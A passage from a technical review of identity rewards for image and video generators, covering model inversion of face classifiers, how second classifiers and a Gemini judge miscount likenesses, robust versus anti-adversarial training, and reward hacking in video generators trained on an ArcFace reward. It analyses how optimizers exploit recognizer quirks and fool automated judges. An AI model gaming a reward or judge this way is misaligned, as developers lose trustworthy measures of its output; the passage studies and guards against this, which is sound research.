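In one case the gain was larger on held-out recognizers than on the one used for selection. *One Image Is Enough* (2026) presents a system that animates a person from a single photograph. For each of several poses, it generates eight candidate pictures in parallel and keeps the one with the highest ArcFace score, then adapts a video generator to the chosen pictures. The adapted generator gained 0.035 on ArcFace, and 0.059 and 0.067 on the held-out recognizers FaceNet512 and SFace. The system's developers argue that exploiting quirks of ArcFace would have produced the opposite order. However, a gain of 0.059 on one recognizer's scale may be no larger than 0.035 on another's, which weakens their argument.

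Their reverse test is more convincing. They chose again from the same candidates using FaceNet512, which picked a different picture in 7 of 12 cases. The resulting generator gained 0.034 on ArcFace, which was not used to choose the pictures. FaceNet512 also scored its own selection slightly lower than ArcFace's, at 0.778 against 0.786. Both scores come from the same recognizer, so a difference in scale cannot explain the gap. In a separate test, 34 people rated how well the videos matched the person's whole appearance, not only the face. The adapted videos received 4 or 5 out of 5 in 93% of ratings, compared with 38% before adaptation. The rescoring covered only 33 pairs of frames from three videos.

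In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026), who work at the biometrics company Innovatrics, used an identity loss from the EdgeFace recognizer to train face compression software. It reduces a photograph to 512 or 1,024 bytes, small enough for a barcode on an identity document. At 512 bytes, on photographs taken in everyday conditions, face recognition wrongly rejected 6.9% of same-person pairs, compared with 24.3% for the common WebP format. A held-out recognizer with a different architecture also made fewer errors with their method than with WebP, at 0.92% and 2.55%. Fourteen recognizers largely agreed on how to rank twelve compression methods.

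The results across these studies are mixed, probably because the systems differed in how strongly they optimized for their recognizer's score and how much freedom they had. Choosing the best of eight pictures is weak optimization and uses no gradient from ArcFace. A compressor has little freedom because it has to reproduce a particular photograph. REFace, by contrast, trained on its recognizer's gradient and had to produce a face for which no correct picture exists.

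### What a second recognizer misses

A fall in scores under a held-out recognizer is evidence of features specific to the training recognizer, but steady scores are much weaker evidence of likeness, because recognizers have a lot in common. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a single rotation, learned from one set of photographs, that turns ArcFace embeddings into those of another recognizer, AdaFace. On a different set, searches that compared the rotated embeddings with AdaFace's ranked the right person first 99% of the time, against 0.08% without the rotation. The two networks therefore arrange faces in nearly the same pattern.

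Some of the agreement between the two networks arises because both are good at recognizing people. But they could also share mistakes, and a test on ordinary photographs can't reveal mistakes that appear only with optimized images. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) found that weaknesses carry over between face recognizers, more strongly when their embedding spaces are similar.

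The three recognizers used for the ALADDIN figures learned from different photographs, but they share an objective and have similar architectures. REFace's excess fall of 0.20 therefore doesn't include the effect of any adversarial features that all three respond to, which would still be part of its remaining 0.39. With a suitable control, the excess is closer to a minimum for how much is not likeness than to an estimate. Rescoring also can't detect a feature that people use and both recognizers miss, so a face could score high on both while looking like a stranger. Some false reconstructions in model inversion carry over to a second classifier in the same way.

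Switching recognizers also doesn't reveal copying, because face-swapping studies usually compare the result with the source photograph itself, and reproducing that photograph raises the score on any recognizer. In Shchekotov and colleagues' comparison, the swapper with the highest WebFace score, 0.63, was CSCS, which they describe as pasting the source face onto the target with little adaptation. In one of their own experiments, they trained ALADDIN with only the identity loss and a realism judge, and nothing to preserve the target's pose, expression or background. The WebFace score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the pose error nearly tripled, so part of the rise may have come from copying the source's pose and expression. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing results with other photographs of the same person.

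A held-out recognizer can even give a higher score to damaged images. ALADDIN trains a network to tell swaps from real photographs, normally using the internal features of a large pretrained image generator. Shchekotov and colleagues tried a weaker version that used only a compressed form of the image. The held-out WebFace score rose from 0.48 to 0.52, but FID, which measures how far generated images are from real photographs in their overall statistics, rose from 4.57 to 17.01. Errors in pose and expression also increased. They attribute the result to the generator satisfying its identity loss "through severe visual artifacts", though the weaker realism check may instead have raised the WebFace score by letting the generator copy more of the source face. In either case, choosing between the two versions by the held-out identity score alone would have favored the one with damaged images.

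## Faces reconstructed from classifiers and rechecked for likeness

Face swappers and restorers work from a picture of the person, so some of the likeness in their output comes from that picture. Model inversion uses only a trained classifier, the person's label and a generator of plausible faces, so anything specific to that person in the result must come from the classifier. Privacy researchers use it to measure how much a model reveals about the people in its training data, but it is also an unusually direct test of whether maximizing a classifier's confidence produces a likeness.

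Most current methods minimize the sum of an identity term and an image-prior term. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general form, which in the notation used above for image priors is

z* = argmin_z [ −log P_T(y | G(z)) + λ L_prior(z) ]

where G(z) is again the generator's image, T the target classifier, y the person's label and λ the weight of the second term. The identity term is 0.69 when the classifier gives the person a probability of 50% and 0.01 when it gives 99%. The prior term keeps the image close to what the generator normally produces. Neither term compares the image with the person.

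The probability in the identity term is also relative. The classifier divides 100% among the people on its list and cannot output "none of these". An image can therefore gain probability for one person by becoming less like the others.

According to *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, successful inversion recovers a person's general appearance across all the training photographs rather than one particular photograph. The result therefore can't be a copy of a single reference picture, a problem that complicates the scoring of face swaps, but it can still include a hairstyle that the person wears in most of the photographs. Rebuilding a face from an embedding stored by a biometric system is a related but separate problem.

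### The usual check

Nearly all studies count successes with a second classifier, trained on the same photographs to recognize the same people. A reconstruction counts as a success if this classifier assigns it to the intended person. Peng and colleagues report that such classifiers correctly identify real test photographs 96.53% of the time on FaceScrub, a collection covering 530 public figures, and 94.87% of the time on CelebA, from which inversion studies usually take the 1,000 celebrities with the most pictures. Judged by such classifiers, several recent inversion methods succeed more than 90% of the time.

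Ho and colleagues (CVPR Findings, 2026) noticed that many of these successes look like strangers, including some to which the second classifier gave a probability above 0.99. To find out how common this was, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that also accepts images. In each query, they showed it one reconstruction and four real photographs of the intended person, and asked whether they depicted the same individual. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Gemini is a general-purpose model that wasn't trained to sort these 530 or 1,000 people, so patterns that mislead the target classifier should be less likely to mislead it.

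They applied this judge to 27 set-ups, covering five published inversion methods, nine target classifiers, three collections of private images (one of dogs) and four collections for training the prior. Four of the set-ups involve classifiers with a defence against inversion. The second classifier counted more successes than the judge in all 27 set-ups. The success rate according to the judge never reached 80%.

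| Method and target classifier | Images behind the prior | Successes by second classifier | Successes by judge | Share of counted successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18 | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% | 71% |
| IFGMI, ResNet18 | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% | 65% |
| IFGMI, ResNet18 | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% | 98% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 26% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% | 51% |
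| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | 90.13% | 79.93% | 20% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | FFHQ | 63.07% | 55.27% | 44% |
| KEDMI, VGG16 | CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% | 29% |
| KEDMI, VGG16 | FFHQ | 42.47% | 38.07% | 60% |

The ResNet18 classifier learned from FaceScrub and the VGG16 classifier from CelebA. Where CelebA also supplied the prior, it supplied pictures of other people.

### Working out the false share

The last column is not in the paper but follows from the error rates it reports. The paper's headline figure, a "false positive rate" (90.09% in the first row), is the share of failures that the second classifier accepts, not the share of accepted images that are failures.

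Take 1,000 reconstructions from the first row. The judge accepts 284 of them and rejects 716. The second classifier accepts 94.58% of the good ones, which is 268, and 90.09% of the bad ones, which is 645. That makes 913 counted successes, of which 645, or 71%, are false. In general, if a is the judge's success rate, S the share of good reconstructions that the second classifier accepts, and F the share of bad ones that it accepts, then

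false share = (1 − a) F / [ (1 − a) F + a S ]

One method can have a higher false positive rate than another but a smaller share of false successes. PLGMI with a CelebA prior has the highest false positive rate in the study, 99.49%, yet only 26% of its counted successes are false, because most of its reconstructions are good. Out of 1,000 reconstructions, the second classifier accepts 726 good ones and 261 bad ones. IFGMI with a MetFaces prior has a lower false positive rate, 72.21%, but the second classifier accepts 14 good reconstructions and 711 bad ones.

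Acceptance by the second classifier is weak evidence that a reconstruction is a likeness. In the first row, it accepts 95% of good reconstructions and 90% of bad ones, so its acceptance raises the chance of a likeness only from 28.4% to 29.4%. In the PLGMI case, it accepts bad reconstructions slightly more often than good ones, so its acceptance is no evidence of likeness.

The second classifier and the judge can disagree about individual reconstructions even when their totals are close. For KEDMI with an FFHQ prior, the second classifier counts 42.47% of reconstructions as successes and the judge counts 38.07%. These totals are close because two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Of the successes the second classifier counts, 60% are false, and it also misses 56% of the reconstructions that the judge accepts.

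The problem also occurs with other kinds of images and with optimizers that don't follow a gradient. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the second classifier counted 66% of the reconstructions as successes and the judge 45%. In another experiment with faces, the optimizer received only the label the classifier chose, with no gradient or probabilities. The second classifier counted 80.94% as successes and the judge 72.91%, and about 26% of the counted successes were false. This result is relevant to reinforcement learning, which also doesn't use the recognizer's gradient.

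### Why the failures carry over

Ho and colleagues explain the false successes as Type I adversarial examples, as defined by Tang and colleagues. The original is a real photograph of the person, and the altered version is the reconstruction. The classifier gives both the same label, but people see somebody else in the reconstruction. Ho and colleagues call this a mathematical equivalence. The observation is correct but fairly weak, since any photograph of a stranger that a classifier mistakes for the person meets the same conditions, even if nobody optimized it. It also does not show whether the classifier is missing features that people use or responding to patterns that they cannot see.

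The stronger evidence comes from a transfer experiment. Ho and colleagues took the reconstructions that the judge had rejected and counted how often the second classifier still assigned them to the intended person. As a control, they drew the same number of photographs of people not in FaceScrub from FFHQ and gave each a random FaceScrub label.

| Method and target classifier | Second classifier | Rejected reconstructions it accepts | Unrelated natural faces it accepts |
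|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18 | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| PPA, ResNet18 | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

In the supplement's many additional set-ups, the second classifier accepted between 41.33% and 93.73% of the rejected reconstructions and at most 0.94% of the natural faces. MaxViT's acceptance rate was about 74%, even though its architecture is very different from ResNet18's. (The main results give 90.09% instead of 89.04% for the first line, a negligible difference.)

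The rejected reconstructions contain something that both classifiers respond to, but it is less clear whether all of it is adversarial, because the control is weak. With 530 people on the list, a random label should agree with the classifier about one time in 530, or 0.19%, and there was no reason to expect a much higher rate for the natural faces. The reconstructions, however, were optimized toward one particular person. Some may have ended up with the right hair, age and face shape while still being recognizably somebody else. A classifier that must pick a name from its list would label such a face as the intended person, but a careful human would still reject it. A harder control would use real strangers whom the target classifier already mistakes for the person, and count how often the second classifier makes the same mistake.

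The four defended classifiers offer some support for the transfer account. Each defence changes how the target classifier learns or how its layers connect, and Ho and colleagues argue that this leaves it with less in common with the second classifier. The second classifier accepted 82.71% of the failures when the target was an undefended ResNet101, and between 14.90% and 40.70% when the target was defended. But its acceptance of good reconstructions also fell, from 89.64% to between 30.65% and 56.39%, so the defences did not affect only adversarial features. The false share of counted successes, by the formula above, hardly improved, at 70% without a defence and between 69% and 80% with one.

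Choosing a defence by the usual measure, the second classifier, can mean picking the one that gives away recognizable faces most often. By that measure, attacks succeeded 34.17% of the time against a defence called TL, compared with 43.47% against RoLSS and 42.52% against TTS, so TL looked safest. By the judge's measure, the rates were 25.09%, 19.46% and 18.44%, which made TL the least safe of the three.

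These transfer rates are probably near the top of the range for held-out judges, because the second classifier is trained on the same photographs as the target, for the same task. The recognizers used to rescore ALADDIN and its rivals were at least trained on different collections.

### How far to trust the judge

All of these shares depend on the judge's accuracy. It was reasonably accurate on real photographs, accepting 93.84% of true pairs from FaceScrub and 94.88% from CelebA, and wrongly accepting 4.41% and 8.25% of pairs of different people. The average success rate stayed within a point of 28.37% when the test was repeated with other reference photographs, with two to five of them, with other wordings, or with the newer Gemini 2.5, although the wording alone caused a spread of about three points. Because both judges are versions of Gemini, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

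Multimodal models are generally not good at recognizing faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked more than two dozen open models yes-or-no questions about pairs of faces. The best averaged 81% over six test sets and several did no better than guessing, while a conventional recognizer reached 97%. Licences kept them from testing commercial models such as Gemini. Narayan, VS and Patel (2025), in *FaceXBench*, included an earlier Gemini and GPT-4o, and found that both had considerable room for improvement on face tasks in general. The reason to use a multimodal judge is therefore that it makes different mistakes from the target classifier, not fewer.

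The judge could also treat reconstructions differently from real photographs. In the supplement, Ho and colleagues compare its decisions with people's. They took 30 reconstructions from each of ten set-ups, showed each image to four people, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The judge accepted 95.16% of the images that people accepted, but also 22.88% of those that people rejected. These percentages fit a split of 62 images accepted by people and 153 rejected, which would mean the judge accepted 94 in total.

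This evidence suggests that the judge is, if anything, too lenient. It accepts reconstructions that people rejected several times as often as it accepts real strangers, perhaps because the reconstructions are near misses or because some adversarial features affect Gemini too. If the same error rates applied to PPA on ResNet18, people would accept only about 8% of the reconstructions, and more than 90% of the counted successes would be false. This is a rough estimate from a small sample that excludes the 85 images people found hardest.

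The usual check, a second classifier, does better in another comparison in the supplement. Of the reconstructions that people considered failures, the judge accepted 15.13% and the second classifier 43.70%. The judge still accepted fewer, but 43.70% is lower than the second classifier's rate in all but one of the 23 undefended set-ups in the main results. Ho and colleagues do not describe the sample, so it may contain more of the easier cases.

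The same research group found evidence that the judge can be too strict. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) took models that give written answers to questions about pictures, trained them to name the people in FaceScrub, and then inverted them. They scored the reconstructions in all three ways.

| Inverted model | Second classifier | Judge | People |
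|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 37.62% | 61.01% | 56.93% |
| InternVL2.5 | 25.05% | 55.05% | 53.42% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 14.62% | 47.92% | 57.22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.21% | 32.03% | 54.48% |

For Qwen, people accepted 22 points more than the judge did. If the same gap held for the PPA reconstructions, people would accept about 51% of them, and at least 44% of the counted successes would still be false. The published figures imply that 71% are false, and the two corrections give more than 90% and at least 44%. The exact share is quite uncertain, but I know of no reading of these numbers in which it is small.

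The human ratings in that table should also be read with caution. They barely differ between models, and inattentive raters would also produce rates this close to one half. Nguyen and colleagues report 4,240 participants for FaceScrub, which exactly matches eight images for each of the 530 people, so each image may have had only one rater.

In the table, the second classifier also errs in the other direction, counting far fewer successes than people did. This fits the transfer account, because a model that answers questions in words has less in common with the second classifier than another face classifier does, so its failures are less likely to carry over. Smith and colleagues likewise find that standard evaluation can understate how much of a reconstruction is recognizable.

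### What the prior contributes

The prior affected likeness more than anything else in the study. Three of the methods attacked the same VGG16 classifier, each with two priors. One prior came from 30,000 CelebA pictures of other people, which resemble the private photographs in style and framing. The other came from FFHQ, a set of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Switching from CelebA to FFHQ lowered the judge's success rate by 25 points for PLGMI and LOMMA and by 31 points for KEDMI.

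The extreme case is MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art. When IFGMI used it in place of FFHQ, the judge's acceptance rate fell from 34.46% to 1.56%, while the second classifier still assigned 72.50% of the results to the right person out of 530. Some of the rejections may be due to the artistic style, and a painted face can be a good likeness. The judge accepts even 4.41% of real strangers in photographs, so it must be applying a stricter standard to these images. In a related case, *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) found that open multimodal models had particular trouble matching ordinary photographs to thermal images, though it did not test artworks. The 98% in the first table is therefore the least certain of the worked shares.

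The dependence on the prior partly helps modern generators, which learn from much larger and more varied collections than FFHQ. An identity-preserving generator also usually receives a photograph of the person, so it starts far closer to a likeness than an inversion method does. The classifiers in these experiments were weak by current standards. The FaceScrub classifiers were trained on 34,090 photographs, a tiny fraction of what ArcFace is trained on, and a recognizer trained on that much more data should leave less room for false successes. For these reasons, a share like 71% should not be taken as an estimate for identity rewards.

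The FFHQ prior produces convincing photographs of faces, but with PPA most of them showed the wrong person. Likeness seems to depend on whether the generator can easily produce the particular person in the kind of picture the recognizer was trained on. People often ask image generators for an oil painting or a cartoon of somebody, which is closer to the MetFaces case. An identity reward could keep rising there with little gain in likeness, and an automatic judge would be a poor way to detect this.

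## Experiments that change the features a classifier relies on

A direct way to test which features cause the false successes is to retrain a classifier so that it relies more, or less, on non-robust features, keep the photographs and the optimizer the same, and see how the reconstructions change. Comparing reconstructions from different classifiers can't show which features are responsible, because the classifiers differ in many other ways.

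### Early work with robust classifiers

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm slightly alters a training photograph in a way that is likely to cause a mistake, and the classifier learns to give the right answer anyway. Patterns that such alterations can erase become less useful, so the classifier relies more on features that survive them, which are usually visible.

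Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used one robust classifier per dataset to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and sharpen low-resolution images, in each case by following gradients that raised a class score. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, found that robust training can harm privacy. On CIFAR-10, it made model inversion feasible, although researchers had thought it intractable. Mejia and colleagues' explanation was that most inputs that strongly activate an ordinary classifier are meaningless to people, so an optimizer nearly always finds a meaningless one.

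Later work came closer to using a classifier as a reward. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steered an image generator with a classifier's gradient and, from the same random seeds, got better pictures with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one. Better pictures of a class are not necessarily closer likenesses of one person, however. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that adversarial training with larger alterations may reveal more about the training data. With faces, Peng and colleagues repeated their alignment experiment on another network, IR152, and reconstruction again improved and then worsened as alignment increased.

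### Training on features people cannot see

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, did the opposite and pushed face classifiers towards non-robust features. They call the method anti-adversarial training. Suppose a training photograph shows Ann. An algorithm alters it imperceptibly so that the classifier leans towards Ben, and the classifier then learns to answer "Ben". The visible face is still Ann's, so only the invisible pattern can lead to that answer. This resembles the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, but it happens continuously during training. The loss is

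L(x, y) + λ · min_δ L(x + δ, y′)

where x is the photograph, y the right person, y′ another person chosen at random, δ the small alteration and λ the weight of the added term. Torp and colleagues kept the ordinary loss L(x, y) because a classifier can't reach competitive accuracy on faces with non-robust features alone.

Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub. They trained five, chosen at random, with the added term and the other five normally, with λ set to zero. They then inverted all ten, using a prior trained on FFHQ. A separate classifier assigned 84% of the reconstructions from the normally trained networks to the intended person, but only 6.5% of those from the networks trained with the added term. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about three percentage points either way, even with only five networks in each group.

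The classifiers remained accurate. In the main comparison, a network with anti-adversarial training correctly identified 93.9% of test photographs, compared with 95.8% for an undefended one. Less accurate classifiers usually reveal less, but this small difference in accuracy can't explain such a large fall in recognized reconstructions. When Torp and colleagues stopped an ordinary network's training early, at 91.7% accuracy, the separate classifier still recognized 63.4% of its reconstructions.

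The reconstructions from treated networks were also much further from the real photographs as measured by FaceNet, at an average distance of 1.22 instead of 0.79. The distance was 1.25 for a network trained on FaceScrub with the names shuffled at random, so it had no consistent face to learn for any name. By this measure, inverting a treated classifier recovered almost nothing about the person.

Because the assignment was random, the added term must have caused the fall. It is less certain that the term worked by making the network rely on invisible features. The main evidence for this is that the treated network became very fragile. When an adversary could change each pixel by only 0.00001 of its range, several hundred times less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph, the treated network's accuracy fell to 11.9%, while the undefended network's was still 96.0%.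 An alternative explanation is that the visible information was still in the network but the optimizer could no longer follow the network's gradients. Smith and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later tried an adapted optimizer on treated networks. The success rate stayed at 5.8% on FaceScrub and rose only from 4.9% to 5.5% on CelebA, which is evidence against that explanation. The effect varies, though. With a stronger inversion method and a different architecture, DenseNet-169, the success rate was 38.9% for a treated CelebA classifier and 82.0% for an undefended one.

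All of the study's measures of success come from outside judges, so they do not include how confident the treated classifiers themselves became. That number is important for identity rewards. High confidence would mean a false gain, in which the optimizer found images that the classifier scored highly but that did not resemble the person, whereas low confidence would mean the optimizer had failed to raise the classifier's score.

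### Memorization as a rival explanation

Torp and colleagues tested many researchers' assumption that a classifier reveals faces because it stores too much information about its training photographs. They deleted the same 97.8% of pixels from every photograph before training. Inversion still succeeded 59.2% of the time, close to the 63.4% for an early-stopped network of similar accuracy. The generator must have filled in much of the face using the general patterns of faces it had learned.

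This result may be less surprising than it sounds, because the remaining 2.2% is about 1,100 pixels. A 33-by-33 picture has about as many, and it can show a fair amount of facial structure. The shuffled-names network is also weaker evidence than it first appears. It memorized 99.6% of its training labels and inverting it still revealed little, but each name belonged to a mixture of people, so there was no single likeness to recover. The randomized experiment is much better evidence about features than either of these.

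### Predicting reconstruction from robustness

Torp and colleagues also asked whether robustness explains why existing defences against inversion work. They measured robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a classifier still gets right after the worst alteration of a permitted size, for 18 classifiers across two datasets and two architectures. Some classifiers were undefended, and the rest were trained with one of three kinds of defence. They then used a regression to predict how often inversion succeeded from ordinary accuracy and from robust accuracy at three sizes of alteration. The regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and an average error of about four percentage points. Ordinary accuracy alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.485 and added almost nothing once robust accuracy was included.

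This is a very close fit, but it comes from 18 related classifiers and a model with four predictors, and Torp and colleagues note that it is only a correlation. With a different inversion method, the pseudo-R² was 0.837. As they expected, the relationship did not hold for defences that work by obstructing the optimizer. For those, using robust accuracy hardly improved on predicting from ordinary accuracy.

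Smith and colleagues then tested the relationship on 52 classifiers, one for each combination of 13 training conditions, two architectures and two face datasets. The conditions were ordinary training, nine defences (including anti-adversarial training), adversarial training at two strengths, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two photographs. When they applied the published regression unchanged to 32 classifiers outside its original scope, the pseudo-R² was only 0.317. Adversarially trained classifiers, for instance, seemed to reveal far less than their robustness predicted.

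They suspected the measurements were flawed. A low success rate can mean either that a classifier holds little recognizable information or that the optimizer failed to extract it. So they adapted the optimizer to cope with the defences, left the classifiers and the image generator unchanged, and kept the highest success rate for each classifier.

| ResNet-152 classifier, FaceScrub | Standard optimizer | Adapted optimizer |
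|---|---|---|
| NegLS defence | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI defence | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID defence | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |

On ResNet-152, the rate rose for 25 of the 26 combinations of training condition and dataset. The increases varied widely, and for NegLS on CelebA the rate rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. With another inversion method, the same adaptations helped for only three of the 13 conditions. Even so, a recognizer that seems hard to exploit with one optimizer may be easy to exploit with another. In reward training, a developer could therefore wrongly trust a reward because one optimizer failed to exploit it.

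### Two judges that disagree

All of these success rates came from one classifier. To test whether its features affected the results, Smith and colleagues adversarially trained a second classifier with the same architecture on the same people, and scored the same saved images with both. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 with the standard optimizer.

| Classifier being inverted | FaceScrub, standard judge | FaceScrub, robust judge | CelebA, standard judge | CelebA, robust judge |
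|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

On FaceScrub, adversarial training appears to be a fairly good defence against inversion under the standard judge, but the worst choice in the table under the robust judge. The robust judge is less accurate on real photographs (93.3% against 96.9%), but that gap is far too small to explain the difference in results.

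Smith and colleagues think the standard judge fails to detect visible facial structure in reconstructions from robust classifiers. Each judge may instead be biased towards reconstructions from classifiers trained the same way it was. Ho and colleagues found that a second classifier with similar training often accepts failed reconstructions too, and the FaceScrub results fit that pattern in both directions. Both explanations could be partly right. Adversarial training discourages reliance on invisible patterns, so the features two robust classifiers share are more likely to be visible, but those features could be a hairstyle or a typical pose rather than the face itself.

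FaceNet distance is a third measure of likeness, and its results are mixed. With the standard optimizer on FaceScrub, reconstructions from the classifier with weaker adversarial training were closest to the real photographs, at a distance of 0.758, compared with 0.806 for no defence and 0.849 for stronger adversarial training. With the adapted optimizer, those from the undefended classifier were closest, at 0.712. These distances support neither the standard judge's low rates for robust classifiers nor a large advantage for them.

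The choice of judge also changes how well robustness predicts reconstruction. Smith and colleagues refitted the regression on 16 of their own classifiers, undefended or with the original three kinds of defence, and tested it on the other 32.

| Pseudo-R² on the 32 held-out classifiers | Standard judge | Robust judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard optimizer | 0.598 | 0.701 |
| Adapted optimizer | 0.655 | 0.740 |

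Refitting the regression alone raised the figure from 0.317 to 0.598. The better optimizer and judge account for the remaining third of the improvement, which brought it to 0.740. The eight adversarially trained classifiers probably also have a large influence. Their robust accuracy was between 63% and 89% under alterations of up to 0.0025 of the pixel range, while no other classifier in the regression exceeded 28%. Since the robust judge gives exactly these classifiers very high success rates, some of the better fit may come from the judge's similarity to them.

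The evidence for the explanation based on gradients was weaker. The gradients of the adversarially trained classifiers visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth. Their alignment, as Peng and colleagues define it, was about 0.4 on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, compared with 0.14 with no defence. Yet across the 32 held-out classifiers, alignment predicted reconstruction with a pseudo-R² of only 0.085. The Trap-MID classifier had an alignment of 0.011, but the adapted optimizer still succeeded against it 87.3% of the time. Smith and colleagues point out that alignment, unlike robustness, depends on the path an optimizer takes.

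### Too many successes or too few

Ho and colleagues found that the standard check counts far too many successes, while Smith and colleagues conclude that it counts too few. These findings are partly compatible, because much of the undercounting comes from weak optimization. A better optimizer can recover more real likenesses even if the judge still counts images of other people as matches. In the NegLS case, the rate measured by the robust judge also rose, from 6.9% to 47.6%, and FaceNet's distance fell from 1.22 to 0.80. Much of that rise is probably real, even if the 69.2% figure is too high.

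The rest of the disagreement concerns the judge, and each finding could hold for a different kind of classifier. Ordinary classifiers would produce many false successes, and robust ones would produce likenesses that a standard judge fails to recognize. The FaceScrub figures fit this explanation well. Compared with the standard judge, the robust judge accepted about half as many reconstructions from the undefended classifier and about twice as many from the one with stronger adversarial training. The CelebA figures fit only the part about robust classifiers, because the robust judge also accepted slightly more reconstructions from the undefended classifier.

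Less robust classifiers do not always produce more false successes. The classifiers with anti-adversarial training were the least robust, and both judges rejected nearly all of their reconstructions. Perhaps their features were too faint for a generator of plausible faces to reproduce, or other classifiers did not share them. False successes may be most common with ordinary classifiers, which use a mixture of visible and invisible features that a similarly trained judge also uses.

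One result from Ho and colleagues also conflicts with the idea that robustness determines likeness. Their Gemini judge accepted more reconstructions from a classifier with the TL-DMI defence (TL in their paper) than from one with the RoLSS defence. In Torp and colleagues' tests on a similar network, TL-DMI was much less robust than RoLSS. When each pixel could change by 0.0005 of its range, accuracy was zero with TL-DMI and 74.4% with RoLSS. This is a single comparison across two studies, and RoLSS is one of the defences that obstruct the optimizer, so better optimization might have changed which classifier's reconstructions Gemini accepted more often.

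Neither Torp and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues asked people to compare the reconstructions with real photographs, and Smith and colleagues say they treat neither judge as the truth. Ho and colleagues collected human ratings of other reconstructions, so those ratings can't be used to decide between the two judges. Showing people the same images that Smith and colleagues scored would be a fairly cheap way to decide.

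### Choosing a recognizer as a reward

These experiments support preferring a moderately robust recognizer as an identity reward. The evidence that non-robust features make a classifier a poor guide to a person's face is good, because it comes from a randomized experiment and the standard judge, the robust judge and FaceNet all agree. The evidence that robust training makes a classifier a better guide than ordinary training is weaker, because it depends heavily on which judge one trusts. Robust training also has drawbacks for recognition itself, which a developer would have to weigh.

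The case for checking results with different kinds of recognizer is stronger. If a generator's outputs score higher on both an ordinary and a robust held-out recognizer, features that only one kind responds to can't explain the whole gain. If only one score rises, the developer should ask people to judge the likeness before claiming it is closer.

These experiments studied inversion, so applying their results to identity rewards is an inference. In inversion, the classifiers cover far fewer people, and the generator is fixed, or nearly so, and works without a photograph of the person. The fall from 84% to 6.5% therefore shows that a classifier's features can matter enormously, but it doesn't measure how much of an identity reward's gain is false. The experiments also used only images, so even the direction of the effect is a guess for speaker recognizers.

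## Generators trained on face and voice rewards

Reward training, unlike model inversion, usually gives the generator a picture or recording of the person, but it also changes the generator. Published training runs show the results, although mostly through scores and judges that the developers chose.

### A face reward for video

Shen and colleagues worked on generators that turn a single picture into a video. In such videos the face often drifts until it looks like somebody else, especially if it is small and the person moves a lot. They collected internet clips in which no face was larger than 100 by 100 pixels, and used them to train three generators with an ArcFace reward. Their system, IPRO, calculates the reward as

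R = (1/F′) Σ_i [ (1/F) Σ_j cos( f(x̂_i), f(x_j) ) ]

where f is ArcFace, x̂_i is one of the F′ generated frames and x_j is one of the F frames in a real video of the same person.

This pool of real frames is meant to discourage copying, but it does not reward variation. With embeddings of length one, a frame's average cosine with the pool equals its dot product with the pool's average embedding. The reward is therefore highest when every generated frame has the same embedding, in the direction of that average, so a face that never changes could score very well.

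The KL penalty counteracts this. At each of the last four denoising steps, the trained generator and the original one predict how the noisy video should change. The penalty is a weighted sum of the squared differences between their predictions, and it counts ten times as much as the reward in the training objective. Training lasted only 100 steps, with 64 videos per step.

The table gives the results for the largest generator, Wan 2.2 A14B. The identity score is the ArcFace similarity between the generated frames and the input picture, measured on 600 scenes with small faces.

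| Version | Identity score | Videos judged hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.578 | 7% |
| IPRO | 0.694 | 10% |
| Penalty ten times as strong | 0.637 | 9% |
| Penalty a tenth as strong | 0.722 | 52% |
| No frame pool | 0.739 | 52% |
| No penalty | 0.754 | 58% |

Shen and colleagues counted a video as hacked if Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret video, judged that the face stayed too close to the first frame. The prompt described stiff faces, missing expressions and too little movement for the scene, along with visible blending or warping. It did not cover whether the video showed the right person, so a lively video of a stranger could pass. The untrained generator had no reward to hack, so the 7% of its videos labeled as hacked gives a rough idea of Gemini's false positive rate. The study does not compare Gemini's judgments with people's.

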